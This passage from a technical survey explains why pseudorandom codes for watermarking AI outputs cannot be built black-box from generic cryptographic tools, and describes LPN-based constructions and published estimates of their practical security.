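The block code built from a PRF fails at a constant noise rate, because no seed length is both long enough to avoid repeats and short enough to survive the noise. In June 2025, two teams proved that no black-box construction from one-way functions can tolerate a constant noise rate. Garg and colleagues also ruled out constructions from nearly every other generic tool in cryptography, up to idealised program obfuscation. Döttling and colleagues ruled out a narrower range of tools, which includes trapdoor permutations, but their proof shows more clearly what those tools lack. Both papers appeared at the TCC conference that year and depend on the same theorem about random noise.

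### The theorem of Garg, Gunn and Wang

The theorem concerns binary, zero-bit, secret-key codes. Each bit of a codeword flips independently with a fixed probability (1 − ρ)/2, and the encoder keeps no memory from one codeword to the next. The encoder and decoder can query a random oracle that nobody else can use. The observer sees only polynomially many codewords but, like the eavesdropper in the 1989 proof, has unlimited computing power.

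The theorem relates three quantities:

- δ is the probability that the decoder misses a damaged codeword.
- μ is the probability that the decoder accepts a fixed string chosen independently of the key.
- ε is the observer's advantage in telling codewords from random strings.

If codewords have n bits and each algorithm makes at most Q oracle queries, then for every constant c,

δ + μ ≥ 1 − Q² · λ^(−ac) − O(Q²√(εn)) − negl(λ), where a = ½ · (1 − ρ²)/(1 + ρ²).

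Q is at most polynomial in λ and c can be arbitrarily large, so the term with c is negligible. If ε is also negligible, δ + μ is at least 1 minus a negligible amount. A decoder can reach a sum of 1 without looking at the text. If it answers "codeword" at random 30% of the time, it misses 70% of codewords and raises a false alarm on 30% of other strings. So under these conditions, no decoder does noticeably better than guessing.

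### Why the 1989 attack fails

Impagliazzo and Rudich's eavesdropper succeeds by learning every query that Alice and Bob have in common. This works because Alice and Bob start without a shared secret, whereas an encoder and decoder share a key sk from the beginning. Both can query the oracle at sk, which an outsider could do only by guessing the whole key. They can also prefix all their queries with sk, which turns a public oracle into a private one. Garg and colleagues know of no earlier separation of this type that deals with parties who share a key.

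Without noise, the two parties need only a private oracle R. The encoder sends a random string r followed by R(r), and the decoder checks that the two parts match. Any proof of impossibility must therefore use the noise. Garg and colleagues convert the code into one that never queries an oracle, instead of designing an attack on it. They show that, because of the noise, this conversion barely harms the code, and then prove that a code without an oracle cannot exist.

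### Moving the oracle into the key

Some of the decoder's queries hardly depend on the text, as when a decoder always begins by querying R at the all-zero string. Others depend closely on it. For example, a decoder might read the first 40 bits of the text as a seed and query R at that seed. Any particular seed appears in only about one random string in a trillion.

Garg and colleagues choose a threshold τ, such as one in a million, and call a query heavy if the decoder makes it on at least a fraction τ of random strings. A decoder that makes at most Q queries has at most Q/τ heavy ones, so a table can hold them all. The converted code works as follows:

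1. Key generation picks sk and runs the decoder on about λ/τ random strings, with random answers to its queries. It stores every query and answer in a table S. The new key consists of sk and S.
2. The encoder runs as before. It takes answers from S where it can and makes up random answers to all other queries.
3. The decoder does the same, with made-up answers of its own.

The table almost certainly contains every heavy query. The probability that a particular heavy query appears in none of the λ/τ runs is at most (1 − τ)^(λ/τ), which is less than 2^(−λ). The key grows by about Qλ²/τ bits, which is polynomial in λ if 1/τ is.

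The conversion does not affect the false alarm rate, because made-up answers and a real oracle's are indistinguishable to the decoder on its own. For the same reason, each codeword remains exactly as random as before. The conversion can cause problems only if the encoder and decoder make the same query outside the table and make up different answers to it. In the block code, this happens exactly when a seed arrives intact.

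### Why noise separates the encoder from the decoder

Let g(x) be one of the encoder's queries when it produces the codeword x, and let f(x̃) be one of the decoder's queries when it receives the damaged copy x̃. Garg and colleagues' main lemma treats x as a uniformly random string. Suppose that, for every string x*, a random string x satisfies f(x) = g(x*) with probability at most α. Then

Pr(f(x̃) = g(x)) ≤ α^(½ · (1 − ρ²)/(1 + ρ²)).

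If the encoder can choose only queries that are rare on random strings, it seldom predicts which query the decoder will make after the noise. The lemma holds for every f and g, however complicated.

The decoder's query function divides all n-bit strings into cells, one for each query. A rare query has a small cell. At 10% noise, about 100 bits of a 1,000-bit string flip. In so many dimensions, nearly all of a small cell lies close to its boundary, so the noise usually moves a random string out of its cell.

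Ordinary error-correcting codes are consistent with this. Their decoders can map many damaged strings back to the same codeword because each codeword lies in the middle of the set of strings that decode to it. Most strings do not lie in the middle of such a set, and the codewords of a pseudorandom code have to be distributed like ordinary strings.

In the block code with 40-bit seeds, f and g both read the seed, and α is 2⁻⁴⁰. At 10% noise, a seed survives with probability 0.9⁴⁰, or 1.5%. The lemma's limit is 4.8%, so no method of choosing equally rare queries could succeed more than about three times as often.

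The proof of the lemma uses hypercontractivity, a property of noise that flattens functions on strings of bits. For a function h, let T_ρh(x) be the average of h over the damaged copies of x. The theorem, which cryptographers often name after Aline Bonami and William Beckner, states that

‖T_ρh‖₂ ≤ ‖h‖_(1+ρ²), where ‖h‖_r = (average of |h(x)|^r)^(1/r).

A norm with a larger r gives more weight to peaks. If a function h is 1 on a cell containing a fraction P of all strings and 0 elsewhere, the average of h² is P. If noise spread the cell's mass evenly over all strings, the average square would fall to P². Hypercontractivity guarantees that the average square after noise is at most P^(2/(1+ρ²)), which is about P^1.22 at 10% noise.

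To apply this, let p_y(x) be the probability that f(x) is the query y, and q_y(x) the probability that g(x) is y. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

Pr(f(x̃) = g(x)) = Σ_y average of (q_y · T_ρp_y) ≤ √(Σ_y ‖q_y‖₂²) · √(Σ_y ‖T_ρp_y‖₂²).

The first square root is at most 1, because the probabilities q_y(x) add up to at most 1 for each x. By hypercontractivity, the sum under the second square root is at most Σ_y P(y)^(2/(1+ρ²)), where P(y) is the probability of y on a random string. The probabilities P(y) also add up to at most 1, and each relevant one is at most α, so the sum under the square root is at most α^((1−ρ²)/(1+ρ²)). Taking the square root gives the bound in the lemma.

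With no noise, ρ is 1 and the exponent is 0, so the lemma imposes no limit. If the noise replaces every bit, ρ is 0 and the lemma gives an upper bound of √α, although the true probability is at most α because x̃ no longer depends on x.

### What the bound means at 10% noise

At 10% noise, ρ is 0.8 and the exponent is ½ · 0.36/1.64, or about 0.11. The bound therefore falls very slowly as the queries become rarer:

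| Threshold for a heavy query | Most heavy queries to store, if the decoder makes one query | Limit on the chance of a match outside the table |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | a thousand | 47% |
| 10⁻⁶ | a million | 22% |
| 10⁻¹² | a trillion | 4.8% |
| 10⁻¹⁸ | 10¹⁸ | 1.1% |

These figures are for one query by each party. If each makes 100 queries, 10,000 pairs of queries might match. To keep the total chance of a match below 1%, the threshold would have to be about 10⁻⁵⁵, and no computer could store the table this would require.

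The theorem avoids this difficulty because it concerns growth rates. If each party makes λ queries and the threshold is λ⁻³⁰, the chance of a match is at most about λ² · λ^(−3.3), which shrinks faster than 1/λ. The enlarged key has around λ³³ bits, which is polynomial in λ but exceeds 10⁶⁹ bits at λ = 128.

The proof therefore gives no useful limit for a specific watermark with a 128-bit key. A code built from one-way functions could still be good enough at a particular key length and noise rate, as the block code sometimes is.

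### Why a code without an oracle cannot exist

The lemma assumed that codewords are random strings, even to someone who knows the key. Counting entropy justifies this assumption. Suppose that an observer with unlimited computing power cannot tell m codewords from m random strings of n bits. Together, the codewords have almost nm bits of entropy. A key of ℓ bits, including the table, can supply at most ℓ of them. The rest must come from fresh randomness, so even given the key, the codewords have almost n − ℓ/m bits of entropy each, on average.

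For example, suppose the key has 10,000 bits and a million codewords are jointly uniform. Given the key, each codeword falls short of full randomness by at most 0.01 bits. By Pinsker's inequality, the key's holder can then tell a codeword from a random string with an advantage of at most about 7%. With 100 million codewords, the limit is 0.7%.

The same counting argument completes the proof. After the conversion, the decoder has a longer key but no oracle. Codewords look random even to someone who holds this key, so the decoder can't recognise them, whether or not they are damaged.

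The theorem covers only codes whose secrecy comes entirely from the oracle. Its argument does not apply to codes that rely on outsiders' limited computing time, because the codewords in such codes can be far from random for someone with the key. For instance, they might satisfy equations that are listed in the key but that outsiders lack the time to find.

The theorem shows that an observer can break the code with an enormous amount of computation but no oracle queries, so the separation follows by the same logic as in 1989. As before, adding a PSPACE oracle also rules out relativizing proofs.

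### From random oracles to obfuscation

The result so far covers only tools that a random oracle can supply, such as one-way functions and PRFs. Garg and colleagues extend it using an idea from Lin, Mook and Wichs (2025). In *Black Box Crypto is Useless for Doubly Efficient PIR*, Lin, Mook and Wichs studied how to look up a database entry without revealing to the server which entry it is and without the server reading most of the database. To describe generic cryptography in one definition, they introduced the crypto oracle, an efficient, deterministic, stateless program B that everyone can query and that alone can query a random function R.

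An example is virtual black-box obfuscation, which lets people run a program without learning anything from its code beyond its inputs and outputs. The crypto oracle offers two operations:

- Obfuscate takes a program C and some random bits. It returns an encryption of C under a key derived from R, with a tag that exposes tampering.
- Evaluate takes an encrypted program and an input x. It checks the tag, decrypts C and returns C(x), or an error if the check fails.

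Obfuscation in turn gives public-key encryption. *Limits on the Power of Indistinguishability Obfuscation and Functional Encryption*, by Asharov and Segev, gives a simplified version of the construction. It starts with a private-key scheme that encrypts a message m by choosing a random r and sending r together with PRF(K, r) ⊕ m, where ⊕ adds bits without carrying. The holder of K then publishes an obfuscated program that performs this encryption with K hidden inside it. Anyone can use the program to encrypt, but only the holder of K can decrypt.

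Lin and colleagues also built a crypto oracle for generic multilinear groups. In these idealised groups, users see only random labels for the elements, and an extra operation lets them multiply the hidden exponents of several elements. Many other tools can be built from these groups, including fully homomorphic encryption, which allows computation on encrypted data.

None of this helps build a pseudorandom code. The encoder and decoder share a key sk, so each can run a private copy of B, using the random oracle with sk prepended to every query as B's secret function R. This turns any code built from a crypto oracle into one built from a secret random oracle, which the theorem rules out. The change doesn't help the observer, who can no longer query B.

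The argument works only if the program B has no memory. If B kept a list of past queries, the encoder's and decoder's copies would hold different lists. A central server that stores every codeword and compares suspect texts with them is a program with memory, and it can recognise damaged text.

As Asharov and Segev recall, cryptographers have known since 2001 that virtual black-box obfuscation is impossible for general programs. Garg and colleagues thus rule out constructions even from a tool too powerful to exist. The practical alternative, indistinguishability obfuscation, only has to make two programs of the same size look alike if they compute the same function. Virtual black-box obfuscation does this too, so the separation also covers indistinguishability obfuscation.

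Crypto oracles gave a weaker result for the database problem than for pseudorandom codes. Lin and colleagues proved that if some crypto oracle is enough to build a secret-key scheme, then one-way functions are too. They ruled out one-way functions only for schemes with two rounds of messages and a server that only returns the entries the user requests, which left the general case open. For pseudorandom codes, the hypercontractivity argument rules out the random oracle itself, so no similar case remains open.

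### Local oracles and an independent proof

Döttling, Müller and Rajasree gave the other proof and described the obstacle differently. In *Paper Summary*, they call an oracle local if, after polynomially many queries, only polynomially many further queries have answers that depend on what the earlier ones revealed, and a simulator can answer all the others convincingly without knowing the earlier queries.

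A random oracle is local because its answer at one point gives no information about its answer at any other. An oracle for trapdoor permutations, which are one-way permutations that the holder of a secret can invert, is also local. Learning that the permutation sends x to y also reveals the answer to the inversion query at y, but the number of such links stays small.

An ideal pseudorandom code, viewed as an oracle, is not local, because a single encoding query that returns a codeword c also fixes the decoder's answer at every string close to c. For a 1,000-bit codeword with up to 100 errors, there are about 10¹⁴⁰ such strings. This makes a black-box construction difficult, since it must relate all these inputs using a tool that relates only a few at a time.

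To make the idea precise, the proof compares two probabilities for each query q that the decoder might make:

- The global weight w(q) is the probability that the decoder makes the query on a uniformly random string.
- The local weight ℓ_x(q) is the probability that the decoder makes the query on a damaged copy of x.

A string x is exceptional if some query has a small global weight but a large local weight around x. Around such a string, the decoder corrects errors by itself, since many damaged copies lead it to the same rare query. Hypercontractivity limits how many exceptional strings there can be. For a random string u and any t > 0,

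average of ℓ_u(q)^(1+t) ≤ w(q)^((1+t)/(1+ρ²t)).

With 10% noise and t = 1, at most about 0.4% of strings have a query with a global weight of at most 10⁻²⁰ and a local weight of 10% or more. This follows from adding up the bounds for all queries with a global weight that small. The number of possible queries does not matter, because their global weights add up to at most 1.

Codewords can't be exceptional much more often than random strings, or an observer could recognise them by the difference. Döttling and colleagues can therefore remove the decoder's oracle queries one at a time. They store in the key the answers to queries with a large global weight, and they simulate the answers to rare queries that are unrelated to the encoder's. Only rare queries that are related to the encoder's can cause errors. Locality keeps the number of these queries small, and each has a small local weight around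 a typical codeword.

Once the decoder makes no queries, a brute-force attack breaks the code. The observer requests encodings of many random bits, adds noise to the results, and tries every possible key. If the observer received codewords, the true key recovers most of the bits, but if it received random strings, probably no key will. If the enlarged key has 10,000 bits, for example, 60,000 random strings are enough to make it almost impossible for any key to recover three quarters of the bits by luck.

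### How far each proof reaches

Both results concern binary, secret-key codes whose bits are flipped independently at a constant rate. Döttling's codes carry messages and Garg's do not, but this makes little difference because an encoder can send a string of bits with a zero-bit code by writing a codeword for each 1 and a random string for each 0.

The larger difference is that Garg's proof applies to obfuscation oracles, while the proof for local oracles does not. An obfuscation oracle is not local in the sense above, because obfuscating a program fixes the answers to evaluation queries at exponentially many inputs.

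This also qualifies the conclusion that Döttling and colleagues draw from their proof, that a binary pseudorandom code requires structure that is both non-local and resilient to noise. Obfuscation has non-local structure but still does not yield such a code. Its related inputs all contain an exact copy of the same encrypted program, and if one bit of that program flips, the tag no longer matches and the evaluation returns an error.

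Döttling's paper shows that the restriction to small alphabets is necessary by giving a construction with very large symbols. Garg and colleagues point to the block code for sub-constant noise to show that the restriction to constant noise is necessary.

### Stronger tools do not help

A separation from one-way functions usually suggests that the assumption is too weak. This is true of key agreement, which can be built from public-key encryption. For pseudorandom codes, however, stronger generic tools do not help. By April 2015, Asharov and Segev had listed public-key encryption, deniable encryption, multiparty key exchange and fully homomorphic encryption among the applications of indistinguishability obfuscation, usually combined with one-way functions or other tools. None of these, alone or together, gives a pseudorandom code for constant noise in a black-box way.

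Asharov and Segev showed that indistinguishability obfuscation does not give collision-resistant hash functions in a black-box way, even together with trapdoor permutations. A hash function is collision-resistant if nobody can feasibly find two inputs with the same output. A crypto oracle can provide such functions by letting everyone query a random function. It cannot provide pseudorandom codes, so the obstacle to building them is different.

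In the proof of Garg and colleagues, a generic tool helps the decoder only after the decoder finds a query that the encoder also made. To find it, the decoder must correct the errors without the tool's help, in codewords that look random even to someone with the key, and the lemma limits how well anyone can do this. A tool that accepted damaged inputs would remove this difficulty. "Noise tolerance" is therefore a good description of the property missing in both proofs, although neither team defines it in general and proves that every construction needs it.

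A recent design shows that noise tolerance is easy to get from a PRF if the codewords need not look random. In *Confidential Error-Correcting Codes*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) first encode a nonce, a value that changes with each codeword, and then use the PRF to mask the encoded message. They guarantee that outsiders can't read the message, which is weaker than guaranteeing that outsiders can't detect it. In experiments with image generators, their watermark consistently outperformed several earlier ones, including one based on a pseudorandom code. The separation therefore doesn't affect a provider who only wants to hide the contents of a mark.

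### Constructions that look inside their tools

*High-Rate Public-Key Pseudorandom Codes for Edit Errors* (2026) summarises the two results by stating that codes for a constant error rate "cannot, in general, be based solely on generic cryptographic primitives". This is accurate if "based on" means a black-box construction and proof. A construction that uses the program code of a one-way function could still exist.

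Excluding obfuscation makes this escape narrower than it was in 1989. Most constructions from obfuscation are not black-box in the strict sense. The public-key encryption construction, for example, obfuscates a program that contains the PRF, so it needs the PRF's actual circuit. Asharov and Segev bring such constructions into the black-box framework by letting the obfuscated programs contain gates that query an oracle. A program can then call a one-way function without containing the function's circuit.

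Lin and colleagues' crypto oracle also accepts programs with such gates, so the separation for pseudorandom codes covers constructions that run cryptographic operations inside an obfuscated program. Döttling and Garg's identity-based encryption relies mainly on a similar technique, placing group operations inside garbled circuits. The separation should cover that technique too, because an ideal obfuscator can hide a program containing those operations at least as well as a garbled circuit can.

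The separations do not cover some uses of code. Asharov and Segev's main example is a zero-knowledge proof about a cryptographic computation, such as a proof that a ciphertext contains a valid vote. The standard method translates the whole computation into a logical formula, but an oracle query has no inner steps to translate. It is hard to see how such a proof would help a decoder find the right query in a damaged text, but neither separation rules out that possibility.

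A construction may combine a generic tool with a specific hard problem. For the database problem, Lin and colleagues can remove the generic tool and keep the specific assumption. For example, if a scheme uses a crypto oracle and the hardness of a Diffie–Hellman problem in a concrete group, one-way functions can replace the oracle, and the group already supplies them. The same step does not work for pseudorandom codes, because the 2025 proofs need codewords that look random to observers with unlimited computing power, and a specific hard problem does not provide this.

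In such a combination, if a structured code can carry a short random seed through the noise, the generic tool, a PRF, can expand the seed into a long mask for an ordinary error-correcting code. The result can carry a long message. The separation shows that the PRF alone cannot carry the seed through the noise.

All the known binary codes for constant noise, from Christ and Gunn's onwards, get this structure from problems related to noisy equations or error-correcting codes. Most recently, *Public-Key Pseudorandom Codes from Distorted McEliece Assumptions* (Dyseryn, Francati and Venturi, 2026) used variants of a problem behind McEliece's 1978 encryption scheme, which disguises an error-correcting code as a random one. The separation explains why cryptographers keep using such problems, but it gives no evidence that any of them is hard.

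## Codes built from learning parity with noise and similar hidden patterns

Christ and Gunn's code tolerates a constant noise rate because it uses the equations of a specific hard problem, learning parity with noise (LPN), instead of treating a cryptographic tool as a black box. The problem starts with a secret s of g random bits and a public table G of random bits, with n rows and g columns. The 1s in each row select bits of s, and the answer for that row is the XOR (sum modulo 2) of the selected bits. For example, if s is 1011 and the row is 1101, the row selects the first, second and fourth bits of s, and the answer is 1 ⊕ 0 ⊕ 1 = 0.

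If all the answers are correct, anyone can recover s from slightly more than g rows by Gaussian elimination. But in LPN, each answer is flipped with a fixed probability η, such as 10%, and elimination combines so many wrong answers that its result is useless. The LPN assumption is that no efficient algorithm can tell the noisy answers from coin flips, even if it has the table.

The correct answers for all possible secrets form an error-correcting code, so the assumption already implies that noisy codewords look random. They look random even to someone who has G, so a provider that kept G as the key and used noisy codewords as the mark couldn't detect its own mark.

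### Hidden checks

Christ and Gunn's solution is to give the table a secret weakness. A parity check is a set of t positions, and a string satisfies the check if an even number of those positions hold a 1. The scheme works as follows:

1. Key generation picks r random checks on n positions. It then picks a random table G whose columns satisfy every check, and a random mask z of n bits.
2. The encoder picks a fresh secret s, computes the answers Gs, flips each bit with probability η and adds the mask.
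3. The decoder removes the mask and counts the satisfied checks. It reports a codeword if the count is clearly above r/2.

The sum of two strings that satisfy a check also satisfies it, so Gs satisfies all r checks before noise is added. An unrelated string satisfies about half of them. Only the checks have to stay secret, so the provider can publish the table and the mask. Anyone can then create codewords, but only the provider can recognise them.

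Without the mask, the decoder would always accept the string of all zeros, which satisfies every check. The mask also protects against an editor who chooses which bits to flip after seeing the codeword. A masked codeword is a uniformly random string whatever the checks are, so the editor cannot learn from it which positions are checked together.

### How many checks survive the noise

Suppose each bit flips independently with probability p. A check remains satisfied if an even number of its t bits flip. To find the probability of this, write +1 for an intact bit and −1 for a flipped one. The product of the t values is +1 if the number of flips is even and −1 if it is odd. Each value averages (1 − p) − p = 1 − 2p, and the flips are independent, so the product averages (1 − 2p)^t. That average is also the probability of an even number of flips minus the probability of an odd number. Since the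 two probabilities add up to 1,

Pr(check satisfied) = ½ + ½(1 − 2p)^t.

For p = 0.1 and t = 10, (1 − 2p)^t is 0.8¹⁰, or about 0.107, so a damaged codeword satisfies 55.4% of the checks on average, or about 5,540 out of 10,000. An unrelated string satisfies about 5,000, with a standard deviation of 50, so the decoder can easily tell the two apart. The proof requires the number of checks to be at most 0.99n, so the codeword needs at least 10,100 bits.

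The decoder in Christ and Gunn's proof is stricter. It accepts a string only if the share of satisfied checks exceeds one half by r^(−1/4), where r is the number of checks. With 10,000 checks, the threshold is 60%. At p = 0.1 and t = 10, a damaged codeword reaches the threshold on average only when there are more than about 120,000 checks.

Here p is the total noise, which includes the encoder's own. If the encoder flips 10% of the bits and the text then disagrees with the result in 45% of places, the factor 1 − 2p becomes 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08, which corresponds to p = 46%. The table gives the number of checks that put a damaged codeword ten standard deviations above an unrelated string:

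| Total noise p | Checks satisfied, t = 10 | Checks needed, t = 10 | Checks needed, t = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90.9% | 150 | 110 |
| 10% | 55.4% | 8,700 | 380 |
| 20% | 50.3% | 2.7 million | 2,100 |
| 46% | barely above 50% | about 10²⁴ | 380 million |

Short checks survive noise much better but are easier to find. An observer with many codewords can test a candidate set of t positions by seeing whether those positions hold an even number of 1s more often (or less often, depending on the mask) than chance would predict. If t stays fixed as n grows, the number of candidate sets is polynomial in n, and an efficient observer can test them all. If t grows faster than log n, the advantage (1 − 2p)^t becomes too small to detect with a polynomial number of checks. Christ and Gunn therefore let t grow in proportion to log n, with a constant that depends on how much noise the code must tolerate.

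### Two ways to justify the code

LPN concerns a fully random table, but the table in this code satisfies secret checks. Christ and Gunn therefore offer two reasons to believe that nobody can tell the two kinds of table apart.

The first option is to make the table so narrow that the difference almost disappears. With n = 10,100 and t = 10, there are about 2¹¹¹ possible checks. In a random table, a given check holds for all g columns with probability 2^(−g). If g is 60, about 2⁵¹ checks hold by chance, so adding 10,000 deliberate ones barely changes the total. Christ and Gunn prove that for a suitable g proportional to log² n, the table's distribution is so close to uniform that even an observer with unlimited computing power can't exploit the difference.

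In exchange, the LPN secret is very short. An attacker could try all 2⁶⁰ secrets in the example. When the secret's length g is proportional to log² n, time polynomial in n is 2^(O(√g)). Christ and Gunn must therefore make the subexponential LPN assumption, which says that LPN resists attacks with this running time, even though it is far more than polynomial in g.

The other option uses a wider table, with n^ε columns for some constant ε below 1, so that ordinary polynomial hardness of LPN is enough. Short checks almost never hold by chance in such a table. With 1,000 columns, the expected number of these chance checks in the example is 2^(−889). Someone with unlimited time could therefore find the deliberately hidden checks, so the code also needs the planted XOR assumption. Under this assumption, no efficient algorithm can distinguish a random table from one whose columns all satisfy a single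 random check on t positions. Christ and Gunn prove that if one hidden check is undetectable in a slightly wider table, then r hidden checks are undetectable too.

Planted XOR is much less familiar than LPN. An earlier version of Christ and Gunn's paper assumed it for tables whose width is proportional to n, until an anonymous reviewer pointed out that a published theorem had already disproved the assumption at that width. Narrower tables avoided the problem without weakening the results. Ghentiyala and Guruswami consider planted XOR the weakest point of this option and showed that a milder version is enough. In their version, the hidden check holds in most columns instead of all of them, which should make it harder to find. The encoder then has to add less noise, so the scheme needs a stronger LPN assumption.

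### Why the separation does not apply

LPN also gives public-key encryption. Michael Alekhnovich's 2003 scheme uses a version of LPN with less noise, and Christ and Gunn describe the scheme as similar to their code, except that Alekhnovich's decoder can't tolerate any constant rate of errors. Their code gives public-key encryption too, since a sender can encrypt a 1 as a codeword and a 0 as a random string. The 2025 proofs rule out black-box constructions of pseudorandom codes from public-key encryption, but LPN can still imply both.

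A designer with black-box access to Alekhnovich's scheme can only encrypt and decrypt, and a damaged ciphertext may decrypt to nonsense. The designer of an LPN-based code can use the underlying equations directly. Adding noise to an LPN sample gives another LPN sample with a higher noise rate, and each parity check involves so few positions that some of the signal remains.

The 2025 proofs don't cover this code, because they apply only to codes whose codewords look random even to someone with the key. Given the key, a 10,100-bit codeword with 10% noise and a 60-bit secret has at most about 4,800 bits of entropy, and the decoder detects the missing randomness.

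### Other hidden patterns

Ghentiyala and Guruswami built a code from a different problem, in which the hidden pattern is a loop in a network. They start from a generator proposed by Oded Goldreich. It takes a random seed, and a public diagram assigns five seed bits to each output bit, which equals

x₁ ⊕ x₂ ⊕ x₃ ⊕ x₄x₅.

The designer hides a "hyperloop" in the diagram, a small group of output bits whose first three places use each seed bit either exactly twice or not at all. When the decoder adds up the outputs in this group, those seed bits cancel and only the products x₄x₅ remain. Each product is 1 with probability ¼, so by the same formula as for noisy checks, the sum of ℓ outputs is 0 with probability ½ + ½(1 − 2 · ¼)^ℓ = ½ + ½ · 2^(−ℓ). For ℓ = 10, the advantage over a coin flip is about one in 2,000. Noise reduces this advantage further, and the decoder combines many codeword blocks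 to detect it.

This code relies on the assumptions that nobody can efficiently find the hyperloop and that the generator's output looks random when the diagram has no hyperloop. Even then, the proof shows only that an observer's advantage shrinks towards zero, possibly slowly, whereas undetectability requires a negligible advantage. For instance, with probability about 1/n⁵, two output bits use the same seed bits in the same order and are always equal. The standard methods for strengthening encryption would destroy the code's tolerance to noise. Ghentiyala and Guruswami call the weaker guarantee tolerable for watermarking, which is reasonable if the aim is to preserve quality but less so if the watermark has to stay secret.

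Another of their codes needs no unproven assumption, but it is secure only against observers with limited memory. It relies on theorems by Ran Raz and others that finding a sparse parity pattern takes either a lot of memory or a very long time. The observer reads a stream of codewords once, in polynomial time, and can store somewhat fewer than n^1.5 bits, where n is the length of a codeword. For a codeword of a million bits, that is about 125 megabytes, ignoring constants. A phone has far more memory than that, and Ghentiyala and Guruswami concede that the code is unlikely to be practical for watermarking. The separation doesn't apply to this code because its security depends on the memory limit instead of a cryptographic tool.

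*Edit Distance Robust Watermarks via Indexing Pseudorandom Codes* instead starts from a local weak pseudorandom function (PRF), whose output looks random on random inputs but depends on only about log n secret positions of the input. Because so few positions matter, a seed can be much longer than in the block code from one-way functions and still work despite constant noise.

Suppose a function depends on only 10 bits of a 1,000-bit seed, and the encoder writes the seed followed by the function's one-bit output. If noise flips each bit with 10% probability, all 10 relevant bits survive 35% of the time. If any change to them makes the recomputed output a coin flip, the received output bit matches the recomputed one about 64% of the time, and the decoder can detect this over many blocks.

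Golowich and Moitra consider this assumption qualitatively weaker than Christ and Gunn's. Their binary code appears to need a secret key, since the encoder must evaluate the secret function. Ghentiyala and Guruswami describe it as secret-key, although *High-Rate Public-Key Pseudorandom Codes for Edit Errors* lists it as public-key.

### The price of a short pattern

Alrabiah and colleagues observed in 2024 that a quasipolynomial-time attack could distinguish the codewords of every known pseudorandom code from random strings. The codes are all vulnerable for much the same reason. A hidden pattern can involve only about log n positions if enough of it is to survive a constant rate of noise, so an attacker has only about n^(log n) patterns to try.

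This number grows faster than any polynomial, so the attack doesn't contradict the definition of a pseudorandom code. But security improves slowly as the code grows. Doubling the length of a codeword multiplies the number of possible checks by about 2^t, or roughly a thousand for t = 10. Adding ten bits to the key of a good PRF makes guessing the key harder by the same factor. Longer checks would help much more, but each additional position weakens the signal, multiplying it by 1 − 2p. One reason to build codes by secretly permuting a known code is to avoid this trade-off.

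### Security at practical sizes

In *Cryptanalysis of LDPC-Based Pseudorandom Error-Correcting Codes*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) calculated what the trade-off means for real parameters. LDPC ("low-density parity-check") codes are codes with short checks, such as Christ and Gunn's. The analysis assumes the attacker has the public key. It covers Christ and Gunn's text watermark and an image watermark that Gunn, Zhao and Song built from a similar code.

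The attacks take far fewer operations than the usual security target of 128 bits, or about 2¹²⁸ operations. In the weakest settings, detecting the watermark takes about 2²² operations, which a laptop can do in well under a second. The image watermark's security against detection is below 46 bits in every setting that Wang and colleagues examined. They put security against removal at no more than 75 bits for text with codewords of up to 2¹⁷ bits, and below 60 bits for images.

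One of the weaknesses comes from how the implementations generate keys and doesn't affect the underlying problem. Christ and Gunn's overview presents a simplified procedure because its proof is shorter. With t = 3 or 4, this procedure almost always produces weak keys for the text watermark. Wang and colleagues recommend choosing the checks first and deriving the table from them, much as Christ and Gunn's formal construction does. This makes weak keys negligibly rare, but key generation takes time proportional to n³ instead of n².

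The other remedy is to use longer checks and codewords. The first two columns below give Wang and colleagues' minimum lengths for 128-bit security against an attacker who tries to recover part of the secret key. The third column converts them to tokens of 17 binary digits, and the last applies the rule of ten standard deviations used above:

| Positions per check | Minimum codeword length | Length in tokens | Total noise the code can tolerate |
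|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 2³² bits | 250 million | 31% |
| 11 | 2²⁶ bits | 3.9 million | 23% |
| 13 | 2²³ bits | 490,000 | 18% |
| 15 | 2²⁰ bits | 62,000 | 13% |

If ordinary text disagrees with a codeword in about 45% of its digits, none of these settings can watermark it. Wang and colleagues conclude that security against removal requires even longer codewords, of more than 2²⁴ bits (about a million tokens) for every choice of t. They compare this with an output limit of 32,768 tokens for language models and at most 2¹⁶ bits for the image generators they considered.

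Their experiments with a DeepSeek language model confirmed that noise is a problem even when each check covers three positions. They varied the temperature, a setting that makes the model's choices more random as it increases. At temperatures of 1.0 and 1.2, the decoder couldn't find the watermark. At 1.4 it succeeded in 60% of outputs, but the text was hard to read and often switched languages. At 1.6 and above, detection improved further, but the text was nearly unreadable.

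These results don't refute Christ and Gunn's theorem, which concerns growth as n increases. A provider could also deny attackers the public key by keeping the table secret, but then anyone adding the watermark would need secret information. Secrecy would not reduce the noise in ordinary text, which is the more immediate obstacle to using this code in a chatbot.

### Insertions and deletions

Parity checks refer to fixed positions, so a single deleted bit makes the decoder read the wrong bits from that point on. Christ and Gunn handle random deletions by replacing each codeword bit with a long random block in which that bit is the majority. The decoder cuts the received string into equal blocks and takes the majority bit in each. Random deletions fall fairly evenly, so the new blocks mostly overlap the old ones and the recovered bits agree with the codeword more often than chance. Each block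 has to be much longer than the entire original codeword, so a codeword of 10,100 bits would grow to well over 100 million.

An adversary can misalign the blocks by concentrating the deletions in one place. Golowich and Moitra avoid this problem by using a large alphabet in which each symbol represents a position in a binary codeword, so the decoder can identify where a symbol belongs even if it has moved. They argue that a useful watermark should survive edits at a constant rate, since even an unskilled user could replace 5% of the words with synonyms.

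*High-Rate Public-Key Pseudorandom Codes for Edit Errors* keeps the alphabet binary and converts edits into bit flips. A known random mapping stretches a string by repeating some of its bits and turns k edits into about k² flips with reasonable probability. The encoder takes a codeword from a code such as Christ and Gunn's, adjusts it to have the form of a stretched string, then compresses it. The adjustment changes up to a quarter of the bits, so the original code must tolerate more than 25% errors.

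Because the number of flips grows with the square of the number of edits, the method handles at most n^(1−c) edits for a constant c above zero, so the fraction of edits it tolerates shrinks as the codeword gets longer. With c = ½, it handles about 1,000 edits in a million bits. One-way functions already give a secret-key code for this many edits, because if the PRF block code uses blocks of about log² n bits, a long enough codeword has more blocks than the edits can damage. The new result gives a public-key code under either of Christ and Gunn's assumptions.

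It also allows long messages. The 2026 codes reach a rate (the share of the codeword that carries the message) close to ½ with bits and close to 1 with a larger fixed alphabet. If local weak PRFs exist, the codes can also tolerate a constant fraction of edits with an alphabet that grows with the security parameter.

### Stronger guarantees from the same codes

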